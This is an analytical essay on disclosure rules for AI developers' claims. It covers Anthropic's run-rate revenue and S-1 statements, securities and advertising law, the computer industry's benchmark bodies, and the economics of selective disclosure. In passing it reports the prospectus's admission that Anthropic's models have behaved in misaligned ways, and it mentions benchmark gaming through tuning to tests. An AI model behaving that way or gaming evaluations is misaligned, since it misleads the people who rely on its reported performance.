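A high run rate may still be a reasonable guide to future sales. If Anthropic's sales stayed at October's level, they would total about $81 billion over the next year, and any growth would add to that. But usage can fall. An unusually busy 28-day period that brings in an extra $100 million raises the run rate by $1.3 billion, even if usage then returns to normal. Ehsan reports that the prospectus warns of a slowdown in run-rate growth, possibly a sharp one, and states that the figure is neither a forecast nor independently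 verified.

The latest monthly increase also looks less typical compared with the earlier ones. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) dates the $65 billion figure to the end of July. If Anthropic calculated it in the same way, the run rate grew by about 4.5% a month in August and September, then by 14% in October. At 4.5% a month, sales would rise by 70% in a year, and at 14% they would almost quintuple. An investor who saw only the October increase could badly overestimate the usual pace.

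What Anthropic has to publish with run-rate revenue depends on whether the figure is legally a non-GAAP measure or an operating metric. The National Law Review calls it a non-GAAP measure, which would require a reconciliation. Many software companies treat similar figures as operating metrics, which need only a definition and an explanation under the 2020 guidance. Companies have a reason to prefer the second label, because the SEC often takes a "zero tolerance" approach to non-GAAP measures that change how a company recognises revenue, according to Cooley. A run rate extrapolates revenue instead of recording it early, so it isn't an obvious breach, but whether investors get the calculation in the table shouldn't depend on the label.

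Anthropic had even fewer duties while it was a private company, because Regulation G applies only to companies that must file regular reports with the SEC. In May 2026, the formula was public only because Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews had obtained it from an unnamed source (Willison, 2026). When Anthropic registered to sell shares, it put the definition and its caveats in a document for which it is legally liable.

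The formula also matters when investors compare Anthropic with OpenAI, whose run rate was $40 billion in August. Axios warns that the two companies may not measure revenue in the same way. For example, if a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $20, one company might count $100 and another $80. GAAP rules determine which figure is right in each case, but a company-defined measure may not follow them.

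### Rules that start from managers' own figures

Regulation G and IFRS 18 cover figures that a company has chosen to publish, while segment reporting rules can force it to publish figures it would rather keep private. Under both US GAAP and IFRS, a listed company must report results for its "operating segments", the parts of the business whose results its chief decision-maker, often the chief executive, regularly reviews when allocating resources.

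Suppose a chief executive gets monthly reports showing that the company's chatbot earns $300 million a year and its coding product loses $200 million. The company's total profit of $100 million does not show the loss, but the segment note normally would. There, the company reports the measure of profit that the chief executive uses, even if it departs from GAAP, and reconciles the segments' total to the profit in its accounts. Regulation G does not treat these figures as non-GAAP because GAAP requires them. A 2023 amendment to the US standard also requires companies to disclose the main expenses that the chief decision-maker regularly sees for each segment.

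The United States adopted this approach in 1997. Before then, companies grouped their activities by industry and could use very broad groups. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (Berger and Hann, 2003) found that companies reported more segments after the change. However, each company follows its own internal structure, so its segments may not match a competitor's. A company can also disclose less by combining similar segments or by giving its chief executive less detailed reports, though having less detail makes the company harder to manage.

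Companies reveal some internal targets when they disclose executive pay. Item 402(b) of Regulation S-K, which the SEC adopted in 2006, requires a company to explain the material parts of its top executives' pay, including the performance goals it depends on. If a bonus depended on reaching $500 million of operating profit, the company would normally have to state that target and how it calculates the profit. Companies usually disclose the target after the year ends, when shareholders can compare it with the result. Smaller companies and "emerging growth" companies have lighter rules, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does not claim emerging-growth status.

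The company may withhold a target if it involves confidential information and publishing it would cause competitive harm. It does not need permission in advance, but SEC staff can ask it to justify the decision. If it withholds the target, it must discuss how hard the target will be to reach. This seems a sensible compromise, because rivals could learn a company's plans from a sales target for an unreleased product. But a description such as "challenging but achievable" gives shareholders very little information, and secrecy is harder to justify for a company-wide profit target once the year's profit is public.

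The rule covers only targets that affect top executives' pay. If an AI developer aimed for 90% on a benchmark and no executive's bonus depended on it, the company could keep the target secret, even if it was important to the research staff.

Companies also have to name the peers they use as a benchmark for their executives' pay. Suppose the chief executives of seven peers earn $6, $7, $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12 million. A board that pays its chief executive the median pays $9 million. If it replaces the two lowest-paying peers with companies that pay $13 million and $14 million, the median rises to $11 million, and the board can still tell shareholders that it pays the median.

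*Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?* (Faulkender and Yang, 2013) found that companies continued to choose highly paid peers after the 2006 rule required them to name those peers, and that the practice intensified at companies with weaker oversight. Requiring AI developers to name their comparators may likewise not make them choose fairer ones. Still, the disclosed list is enough for a critic to recalculate the median with a different group.

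### Evidence on company-defined measures

Black and Christensen write in *Policy implications of research on non-GAAP reporting* that companies used non-GAAP measures less often for a while after Regulation G took effect, but that use then grew steadily to a record high. The SEC wanted to stop misleading figures, and a company that publishes a clear reconciliation is following the rules, so the increase does not show that the rule failed. A better test would be whether the figures became more accurate guides to later results.

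Compliance remains a problem, though. Free Writings reports that non-GAAP measures were the most frequent topic in SEC staff comment letters in the year to June 2025, and have been among the top three in almost every year since 2013. These letters show where staff see problems, but not how many companies mislead investors, because staff choose which filings and topics to examine.

Research from before Regulation G supports both sides of the argument over these measures. *Assessing the Relative Informativeness and Permanence of Pro Forma Earnings and GAAP Operating Earnings* (Bhattacharya, Black and colleagues, 2003) found that companies' adjusted earnings were more informative to investors and more lasting than GAAP operating earnings. *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman, 2003) found that companies that left out more expenses had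 lower future cash flows, and that investors did not fully allow for this when the companies announced their earnings.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a company earns $50 million under GAAP after paying $30 million for a fire and $20 million for reorganising its offices. It leaves out both costs and reports an adjusted profit of $100 million. If the fire was a one-off but the company reorganises every year, next year's profit will be about $80 million. As a forecast, the adjusted figure is $20 million too high and the GAAP figure is $30 million too low. Leaving out the fire helps investors predict profit, but leaving out the reorganisation makes the company look more profitable than it is. Readers can separate the two effects only if the reconciliation lists each cost separately.

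Black and Christensen think SEC staff may have restricted some adjustments too much, and they recommend slightly looser enforcement. They also want regulators to consider giving auditors a more direct role. The fire example supports allowing some adjustments, since banning all of them would leave investors with the worse forecast. It gives no reason to relax the duty to list each adjustment, because listing them takes the company little effort and lets investors reverse the ones they reject.

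### Which rules work without a standard measure

The main obstacle to applying these rules to AI is that developers have no equivalent of GAAP. A listed company has to calculate net income every year under rules it did not write, even when the result is unflattering, so the "nearest GAAP measure" already exists. An AI developer has no such figure for most of its claims. If it could choose the "standard" result itself, it could pick a weak one, much as a fund manager picks an index that is easy to beat.

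The duties to reconcile a company's own figure with the standard one, and to give the standard one equal prominence, therefore work for AI results only where an independent body has set the test conditions. ARC Prize has done this for ARC-AGI-3 with its Standard harness, so a developer could start from that score and explain how its own harness changed it. A developer's private test of how often a model makes things up may have no standard score to start from.

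Property companies offer a partial solution. They commonly report "funds from operations", a measure defined by their trade association, NAREIT. SEC staff accept the definition that was in force on 17 May 2016, and a company that departs from it must follow the usual rules on adjustments. An AI industry body could similarly fix a harness, a number of attempts and a scoring rule for each popular benchmark. But property companies still reconcile their measure to GAAP earnings, so the trade association's definition is not the only standard. An AI body controlled by developers would also have an incentive to set conditions that suit its members.

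Other financial rules work without a common measure. The 2020 guidance would suit almost any AI test, including a private one, because a company following it only has to define the metric, explain its purpose and disclose changes. For example, a developer that switched from scoring one attempt per task to scoring the best of five would disclose the change and its effect on the score.

The ban on confusing names would also be easy to apply to AI claims. SEC staff object if a company calls a figure "gross profit" but calculates it differently from gross profit under GAAP. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so by the same reasoning it should have labeled its score differently, for example as "SWE-bench Verified, 477-task subset".

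The requirement to treat gains and losses alike would matter whenever a developer removes faulty tasks. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, but ten tasks wrongly reject its correct answers and six wrongly accept its incomplete work. If the developer removes only the ten that lowered the model's score, the score rises to 60 out of 90, or 66.7%. If it removes all 16, the score is 54 out of 84, or 64.3%. The second calculation is fairer and requires no outside standard.

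Segment reporting suggests a way to limit selective reporting. A developer could publish the results that its leaders reviewed when they decided to release a model, including those left out of the announcement. Leaders who wanted to hide a result would then have to make the decision without it. This would be more useful for safety claims than a fixed list of benchmarks, since new models may have dangers that no existing benchmark measures. But leaders could ask for vague summaries instead of scores, and some results would be too dangerous to publish in full.

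The pay rules show how a developer could disclose targets without announcing its plans in advance. It could write down the target before training, then publish it with the result when the model comes out. By then, a rival would gain little from knowing that the developer had aimed for 90% on a programming test. A developer that claimed competitive harm could withhold the number but would still have to state that a target existed and whether the model had met it. This requirement goes slightly further than the pay rules, and it would prevent a developer from mentioning only the targets it had met.

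## What laws and industry rules already require

AI developers have no general duty to disclose their targets, but some must publish results about the dangers of their models. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI since 2024, and the public reporting these laws require is mostly about catastrophic risks. Ordinary advertising and securities law covers other claims, such as a company's announcement of a record score on a programming test.

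### What the AI laws ask for

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

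| Law or code | Must the developer publish results? | Must it name a comparator? | Must it state a target or threshold? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, by the time of release | No | No targets, but it must describe how it defines its own thresholds | The state attorney general can sue |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No | Much the same as in California | A new state office oversees developers, and the attorney general can sue |
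| EU AI Act | No, but it must document results and give them to the EU's AI Office on request | No | No | The AI Office can demand documents, test models and impose fines |
| Code of Practice | A summary where the public needs it to assess or reduce risks, and a full report to the AI Office | Only to claim that a model is as safe as a reference model | It must define its own tiers of risk | The AI Office, and outside evaluators unless an exemption applies |

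The table does not cover Illinois's SB 315, a separate state measure.

None of the four requires a developer to compare its model with a rival's. The American laws also let the developer decide how much detail a summary contains. SB 53 prescribes no test, number of attempts or margin of error, so a system card could probably comply while omitting most of the details in the STREAM reporting standard.

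Under SB 53, a developer also writes its own thresholds. If it makes a material change to its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This helps readers notice when a threshold has been reworded, as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons was. But the developer does not have to show how its current models would fare under the old wording.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes, so bad publicity may deter a large developer more than the fine.

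The EU's rules give more information to the regulator than to the public. Under the Code of Practice, a developer's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the conditions under which the developer's reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. Both are close to details that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three system cards they compared. Readers outside the AI Office may get only a high-level summary.

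The AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $35 billion in turnover, the maximum would be about $1 billion, a much stronger deterrent than California's penalty.

The AI Act regulates some capability claims. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. This duty begins only when the Act's high-risk rules take effect, and it does not require a comparison with other products.

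### Advertising and "AI washing"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and the cost of testing it. If an advertisement claims a particular kind of proof, such as a laboratory test, the advertiser must have it.

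In 2025, the FTC applied this rule to Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the detector to work only on academic writing, and that independent tests found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado settled, and the FTC's order forbids it to make such accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

Even if the detector had been 98% accurate on academic writing, the advertisement would have misled people who wanted to check blog posts. A release announcement could mislead readers in the same way if a developer uses scores on short, self-contained programming puzzles to claim that its model can maintain a company's software.

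The FTC encourages companies to name competitors in advertisements because truthful comparisons help buyers, but it expects the basis of the comparison to be clear. Competitors can also sue under the federal Lanham Act. If a company claims that tests prove its product is better, a rival can win by showing that the tests do not support that conclusion, without having to prove that its own product is better.

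Vague boasts are harder to challenge than specific claims. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", an appeals court ruled in 2000 that the slogan alone was an opinion. The court found that it became misleading when Papa John's used it with advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claims affected what customers bought. OpenAI's description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" is similarly vague on its own, but a court might take it more literally if it appeared beside a table of scores that seemed to prove it.

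EU law has a stricter test for comparisons. Under a 2006 directive, an advertiser that compares its product with a competitor's must do so objectively, using features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". In 2017, the EU's highest court considered advertisements in which Carrefour compared prices in its hypermarkets with those in a rival's smaller supermarkets. The court held that such a comparison could mislead unless the advertisement itself clearly disclosed the difference between the stores. A developer that compares a model on a powerful harness with a rival on a basic one makes a similar comparison.

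The SEC brings cases over "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company does with AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges of making false claims about their use of AI. In 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of falsely telling investors that AI completed purchases almost entirely without human help. They alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers abroad completed the orders.

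### When an accurate table can mislead

These "AI washing" cases are about allegedly false statements, but a developer can also mislead with a table in which every number is correct. American law distinguishes a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because it leaves something out, from a pure omission, which is silence about a subject. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over a half-truth under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but not over a pure omission. The court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them he had dessert.

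The FTC makes a similar distinction but can sometimes act against silence too. In a 1984 case, International Harvester had failed to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spray from its tractors. The FTC decided the silence was not deceptive but was unfair, because the injuries were so serious.

The table applies this distinction to claims about AI models. Its verdicts are rough, because a court would also consider who was likely to read the claim and whether the missing fact would have affected their decisions.

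| What the developer publishes | What it leaves out | Likely position in American law |
|---|---|---|
| Five favourable scores, with no wider claim | Fifteen less favourable scores | Usually lawful |
| The same five scores under the heading "Our model leads in programming" | Several programming tests it lost | Probably misleading if buyers take the heading to cover programming in general |
| Its own score beside a rival's | The rival's weaker harness | Probably misleading if buyers would assume equal conditions |
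| "Our tests found no serious danger" | A test that did find one | Probably misleading, and possibly a breach of SB 53 if the danger is catastrophic |

The first developer can therefore make a tie look like a lead without saying anything that American law would normally treat as deceptive. A rival has a better argument under European law, because five benchmarks chosen for their flattering results may not be "representative". But the directive does not specify how many benchmarks a fair table needs, and the developer could argue that these five matter most to its customers.

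OpenAI's table for Astra resembles the third case because it compares results from different harnesses, although a footnote disclosed Astra's own harness and many readers of a release announcement are engineers. The FTC judges an advertisement by how a reasonable member of its intended audience would understand it, so a legal challenge would depend on evidence of how buyers read the table. Experienced technology journalists repeated the comparison, which suggests that the footnote was not clear enough.

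### What Anthropic told investors about Claude

Anthropic made several claims about its models' performance in its S-1, the registration document for its share sale, which it filed publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 November. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the amended version stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, and that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

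Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. If Claude made 90 one-line corrections and engineers wrote ten features of 200 lines each, Claude would have made 90% of the contributions but written only about 4% of the lines. The prospectus also does not state how much of Claude's code is used without human changes.

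The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If "contributions" means the volume of code and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, engineers wrote the other 10% of a total 45 times as large. Each engineer would then have written about 4.5 times as much code as in 2024, even though Anthropic reports that its engineers now spend less time writing code line by line. Claude's share would have to be about 98% (1 − 1/45) for engineers to have written no more than before. "More than 90%" could mean 98%, or the two figures may count different things.

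A 45-fold increase in code is also a poor measure of progress, because a longer program is not necessarily a better one. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic does name its comparator, the 2024 average. That year is a natural baseline for measuring the effect of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which became available in February 2025. But it probably also makes the increase look larger than a comparison with 2025 would.

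Anthropic also compares the value of its staff's Claude use with personnel costs to show how heavily they rely on it. Rai reports that the value of internal use, at customer prices, first exceeded monthly personnel costs in April 2026. Those costs exclude pay in shares, which makes the comparator smaller. If a company pays its staff $100 million in cash and $150 million in shares, $120 million of AI use exceeds cash pay but is less than half of total pay.

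Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the S-1's statement that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and calls it one of the few concrete product figures in the document. To check it, a customer would need to know which tasks Anthropic counted and whether the two models did them equally well. If Opus 5 costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, and Opus 5.5 costs $0.60 and succeeds 70% of the time, the cost per success falls from $1.25 to about $0.86, a saving of 31% rather than 40%. The comparison with Opus 5 also doesn't help a customer choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

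Mint counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages of Anthropic's prospectus, the first of which is that the company's models have already behaved in unintended and misaligned ways. The company also warns that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and that no training run is guaranteed to succeed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

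Anthropic has a legal incentive to include these warnings, because investors will find it harder to claim that the company hid a danger it described. American courts have sometimes found it misleading to warn that something "may" happen when it already has, so admitting the past behaviour helps the company as well as readers. Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the S-1 plays down the danger considerably. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary business problem.

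### Liability for a registration statement

Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, that the shares began trading the next day, and that the offering closed on 20 November. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of registered shares sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement when it became effective. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep other statements from misleading. Buyers need not prove that the company intended to deceive, and usually need not show that they read the registration statement. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated the claims with reasonable care, but the company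 cannot use that defence.

Damages under Section 11 could be far higher than a fine under SB 53. If a false statement caused the shares to fall from $83 to $80, and everyone who bought in the offering could claim the difference, Anthropic would owe about $3.4 billion. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused some of the fall. Section 11 does not cover the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately to seven companies at the same time, because those shares were not registered.

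The claims about Claude would create liability only if they were materially false or misleading. Investors would have to show more than a vague definition, for example that Anthropic counted trivial edits as contributions to reach 90% and that this would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Infobae reports that the prospectus warns that some operating figures come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. That warning gives investors reason to be careful, but it would not excuse a false figure.

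Opinions have more protection than factual claims, since a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Rai quotes a passage in which Anthropic says "we believe" its internal use of Claude is continuously accelerating its development and strengthening its lead. If Anthropic had internal results that seriously undermined that belief, the words "we believe" might not protect it.

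SEC rules do not require a prospectus to include benchmark scores, so omitting a bad score would normally lead to liability only if the omission made something else in the document misleading. The lack of a disclosure requirement also allows selective tables in release announcements, but the penalty for a half-truth is much larger in a prospectus.

The SEC does not certify the claims in Anthropic's S-1, and the cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy. The National Law Review explains that SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its business claims during the confidential review. The SEC normally publishes the staff's letters no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so outsiders may later learn whether staff questioned the 90% figure.

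### The computer industry's rules

Computer makers had similar disputes in the 1980s, when companies ran their own versions of popular database tests and advertised the results. In 1988, the industry set up two bodies to write common rules, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) for databases and the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) for processors and other computer parts. MLCommons, an industry group founded in 2020, runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models.

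All three allow companies to name competitors in published comparisons, but they control how companies use the results.

| Body | What a published comparison needs | Who reviews official results | What can happen after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | The speed, the price for that speed and the date when customers can buy the system, all from the same benchmark | A certified auditor or, for some benchmarks, other members | The TPC can withdraw a result, order a company to stop an advertisement and impose a fine |
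| SPEC | The exact measure, the basis of the comparison and the date of the data | SPEC members, before the result appears on its website | SPEC can ask for a correction and mark a result as non-compliant |
| MLCommons | The benchmark, its version, the category of entry and a way to find the official result | Other companies that submitted results | MLCommons can require a company to correct or withdraw the claim |

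TPC requires companies to publish the price of the system they test, so a company can't win on speed alone by building a very expensive machine. Suppose one system handles a million transactions a minute and costs $1 million, while another handles 1.2 million and costs $3 million. The second is 20% faster but costs two and a half times as much per transaction. An AI developer could similarly report the cost of a score it achieved at maximum reasoning effort.

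SPEC's processor benchmarks address the problem of special harnesses with two scores. For the "base" score, a company must use the same software settings across all programs in the same language, while for the optional "peak" score it can tune the settings for each program. A company that publishes a peak score must also have a base score. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra work in much the same way.

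MLPerf's rules limit how much a company can benefit from picking its best run. In the training benchmarks, a company trains a model to a fixed level of quality several times, drops the fastest and slowest runs, and averages the times of the rest. If five runs take 40, 42, 43, 45 and 60 minutes, the official result is 43.3 minutes, and the company cannot advertise 40 minutes as its official time. Companies must all train an equivalent model in the "closed" category but can change the model in the "open" category, so an accurate comparison has to state which category the results came from.

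These bodies have enforced their rules against large companies. In August 2009, Oracle advertised that it would soon reveal database results on Sun computers that would beat IBM's. It had not yet published a TPC result to support the claim, so the TPC fined it $10,000 and told it to stop running the advertisement. In October, Oracle published a result of about 7.7 million transactions a minute, which beat IBM's 6.1 million. The fine was trivial for Oracle, but the case shows that the rule required evidence at the time of the claim, even when the claim later proved right.

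In 2024, SPEC made a much larger correction, marking more than 2,600 results for computers with Intel processors as non-compliant. It did so because Intel's compiler, the software that turns code into instructions for the processor, contained an optimisation designed around one of the test programs. The results looked valid when first published, and outsiders could find the problem only because SPEC required companies to disclose enough detail about the software. The closest equivalent in AI is a model trained on a benchmark's answers.

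Companies accept the TPC, SPEC and MLPerf rules partly because those names are trademarks. A company that ignores the rules can run a similar test but cannot freely advertise the score as an official result. Buyers also trust an official score more than a company's own test, and some ask for one before they buy. The companies help to write the rules, and each accepts scrutiny of its own results because it can scrutinise its rivals' results.

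A company can still submit results only for the MLPerf tests on which its hardware does well, or stop taking part. The rules therefore make published comparisons fairer but do little to stop companies from withholding results. Similar rules would be harder to enforce for AI models, because many benchmarks are free for anyone to run and their creators have never asked developers to follow rules on advertising.

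### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to show what information is missing without requiring developers to supply it. The paper describes a working website that combines scores from leaderboards, developers and independent testers. The website covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

For each result, the website records the exact subset of the benchmark and the scoring rule. For example, a reader can trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, and see that the score may not be comparable with one on the full MATH benchmark.

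| Signal | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the main settings needed to repeat the test |
| Completeness | How much of the benchmark's documentation is available |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score |
| Comparability | Whether test conditions differ, or scores for the same model differ by more than 5% |

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they checked lacked at least one basic setting, usually the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, or the maximum answer length. None of the records for multi-step tests included the evaluation plan and limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both developers and outside testers, the developers had filled in none of the basic settings, while the outside testers had filled in 16.6%.

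These rates may overstate how much developers conceal, because the website's sources could have missed settings that appear in a system card. An unreported temperature setting may matter little if the developer does not let customers change it. The unreported limits are more serious, because a cap on the number of turns halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's test of browser vulnerabilities.

Few people seem to check other people's results. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a score from only one party. Among the pairs with scores from several parties, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5%. In a narrower group of 181 cases with results from several organisations, 94 (51.9%) differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences could be noise, because the website uses the same 5% threshold for every benchmark, whether it has 50 questions or 5,000.

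Evaluation Cards do not give grades or pass marks, and developers face no penalty for leaving fields empty. Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier standards were rarely adopted because they required people to fill in new forms, so the Evaluation Cards website collects most of its information automatically. Evaluation Cards are therefore easier to start than a scheme like the TPC's, which needs auditors and companies willing to submit results. But the website cannot recover a score that a developer never published, and a developer that doesn't mind having an incomplete card has little reason to publish more.

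## Whether to require named comparators, and how a rule could work

In theory, developers should want to avoid incomplete cards, because readers should assume the worst about whatever is missing. Economists showed in 1981 that this suspicion can push a seller to reveal everything, including bad news. If it worked that way for AI, a ban on false claims would be enough, without a law requiring full results or a named comparator.

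### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may leave off the label, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises "at least six" on the label, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

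The same reasoning applies to benchmark scores. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a test. Buyers know the five scores but not which model got which. If every developer stays silent, buyers expect 70% from each model, so the developer with 90% gains by publishing. The other four now average 65%, so the developer with 80% publishes too, followed by the ones with 70% and 60%. The last developer can stay silent, but buyers know that its model scored 50%. Economists call this unravelling.

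Unravelling requires that buyers know the developer has a score, that publishing it costs little, that outsiders can check it, and that buyers are suspicious enough of silence. Claims about AI often don't meet these conditions.

Buyers usually can't tell which tests a developer has run. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye, in which a seller with bad evidence can pretend to have none. Suppose five more developers enter the market without running the test, and their models would also average 70% if tested. If the developers with 50% and 60% stay silent, the seven silent models average 65.7%. Buyers then rate both developers' models higher than if they had published, while the developer with 70% still prefers to publish. Buyers underrate the five untested models by 4.3 points on average, because their developers can't prove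 that they never ran the test.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a salesman who can hide any of his data but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell that something is missing, he assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything. In another version, the salesman reports only the data that help his case. A developer that publishes five benchmark scores is usually in this second situation, because readers don't know how many other scores it has.

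The number of hidden results can matter more than the published scores. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives the example of a manager who hides poor returns by pretending that a trading record is shorter than it is. A developer that ran 20 benchmarks can likewise pretend that it ran only five. If its model is as good as a rival's and wins each test half the time, it will win all of five tests only about 3% of the time, but at least five of 20 more than 99% of the time. Five reported wins could therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many tests the developer ran.

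Publishing can also harm the seller. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) showed that sellers below a certain quality will then stay silent. Suppose all five of the original developers have run the test, but publishing harms each of them as much as losing 12 points of score would, perhaps because the details would help rivals. The developer with 90% still publishes, since 78 is better than 70, and so does the one with 80%, since 68 is better than 65. The developer with 70% would be left with 58, which is less than the silent models' average of 60, so every developer scoring from 50% to 70% stays silent.

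*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) argues that full disclosure can return if firms that find proof too expensive can publicly spend a smaller sum on an unverified statement instead. Buyers believe the statement because the firm has spent as much as its good news is worth. This mechanism is unlikely to help with release announcements, because posting an unverified score costs almost nothing.

Readers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. Sensoy found that investors put more money into funds that beat their declared index, even when the index was a poor match.

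The theory nevertheless suggests a fairly light mandate. Grossman distinguishes a duty to disclose from a ban on lying, and under his assumptions the duty adds nothing to the ban, because buyers already know that the seller has counted the apples. Readers of AI claims would similarly know which results a developer has if a rule required developers to list every benchmark they ran, even without the scores. Developers with decent results would then have a reason to publish them, and readers could ask about any missing scores.

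### Objections to a mandate

Developers could tune their models to any test the law required. The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. This is a strong objection to a compulsory list of benchmarks, but a weak one to a rule that lets developers choose their tests and requires them to disclose the choice. Outsiders can also look for signs of tuning, such as a gap between a model's scores on public and hidden tasks. ARC Prize verifies a submission on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test, only if those two scores are within three percentage points of each other.

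Some safety results could help attackers. The AAIMES Network suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer whose model has the weakness. For example, if testers try 500 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards and 15 succeed, the public could learn the 3% success rate without seeing the prompts. A high rate might still encourage an attacker, but customers need it to judge the safeguards.

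Secrecy protects a test from tuning, but testers cannot keep a test completely secret while they use it. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize must send its hidden tasks to the developer's servers. It requires the developer to agree to retain no data, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time and plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes another, fully private set of tasks. A mandate could speed up leaks if it made more developers run the hidden test more often. A regulator could limit this by allowing one official run per release, though the result would be noisier than an average of several runs.

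Benchmarks can also become outdated before a regulator finishes a rule about them. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026 and Astra scored 62.7% six weeks later. A law that named this test could soon force developers to report a figure that no longer distinguishes between models. A better law would refer to whatever test a developer cites, and would let the developer drop a saturated benchmark if it explains why and publishes a final score.

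Testing costs money too. At the prices customers pay, ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $359,000 in total, and each exceeded the $10,000 maximum per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. That total is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the level at which most duties under California's SB 53 begin, but nearly a fifth for a company with revenue of $2 million.

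An exemption for small developers would therefore make sense, but those without verified scores could still lose sales if customers came to expect them. ARC Prize generally restricts its verified leaderboard to commercial services with revenue above $10 million a month, although it also verifies a few exceptional open-source submissions. Developers of open models have an advantage because anyone can download and test their models. Requiring developers to list tests they have already run would cost them very little, whatever their size.

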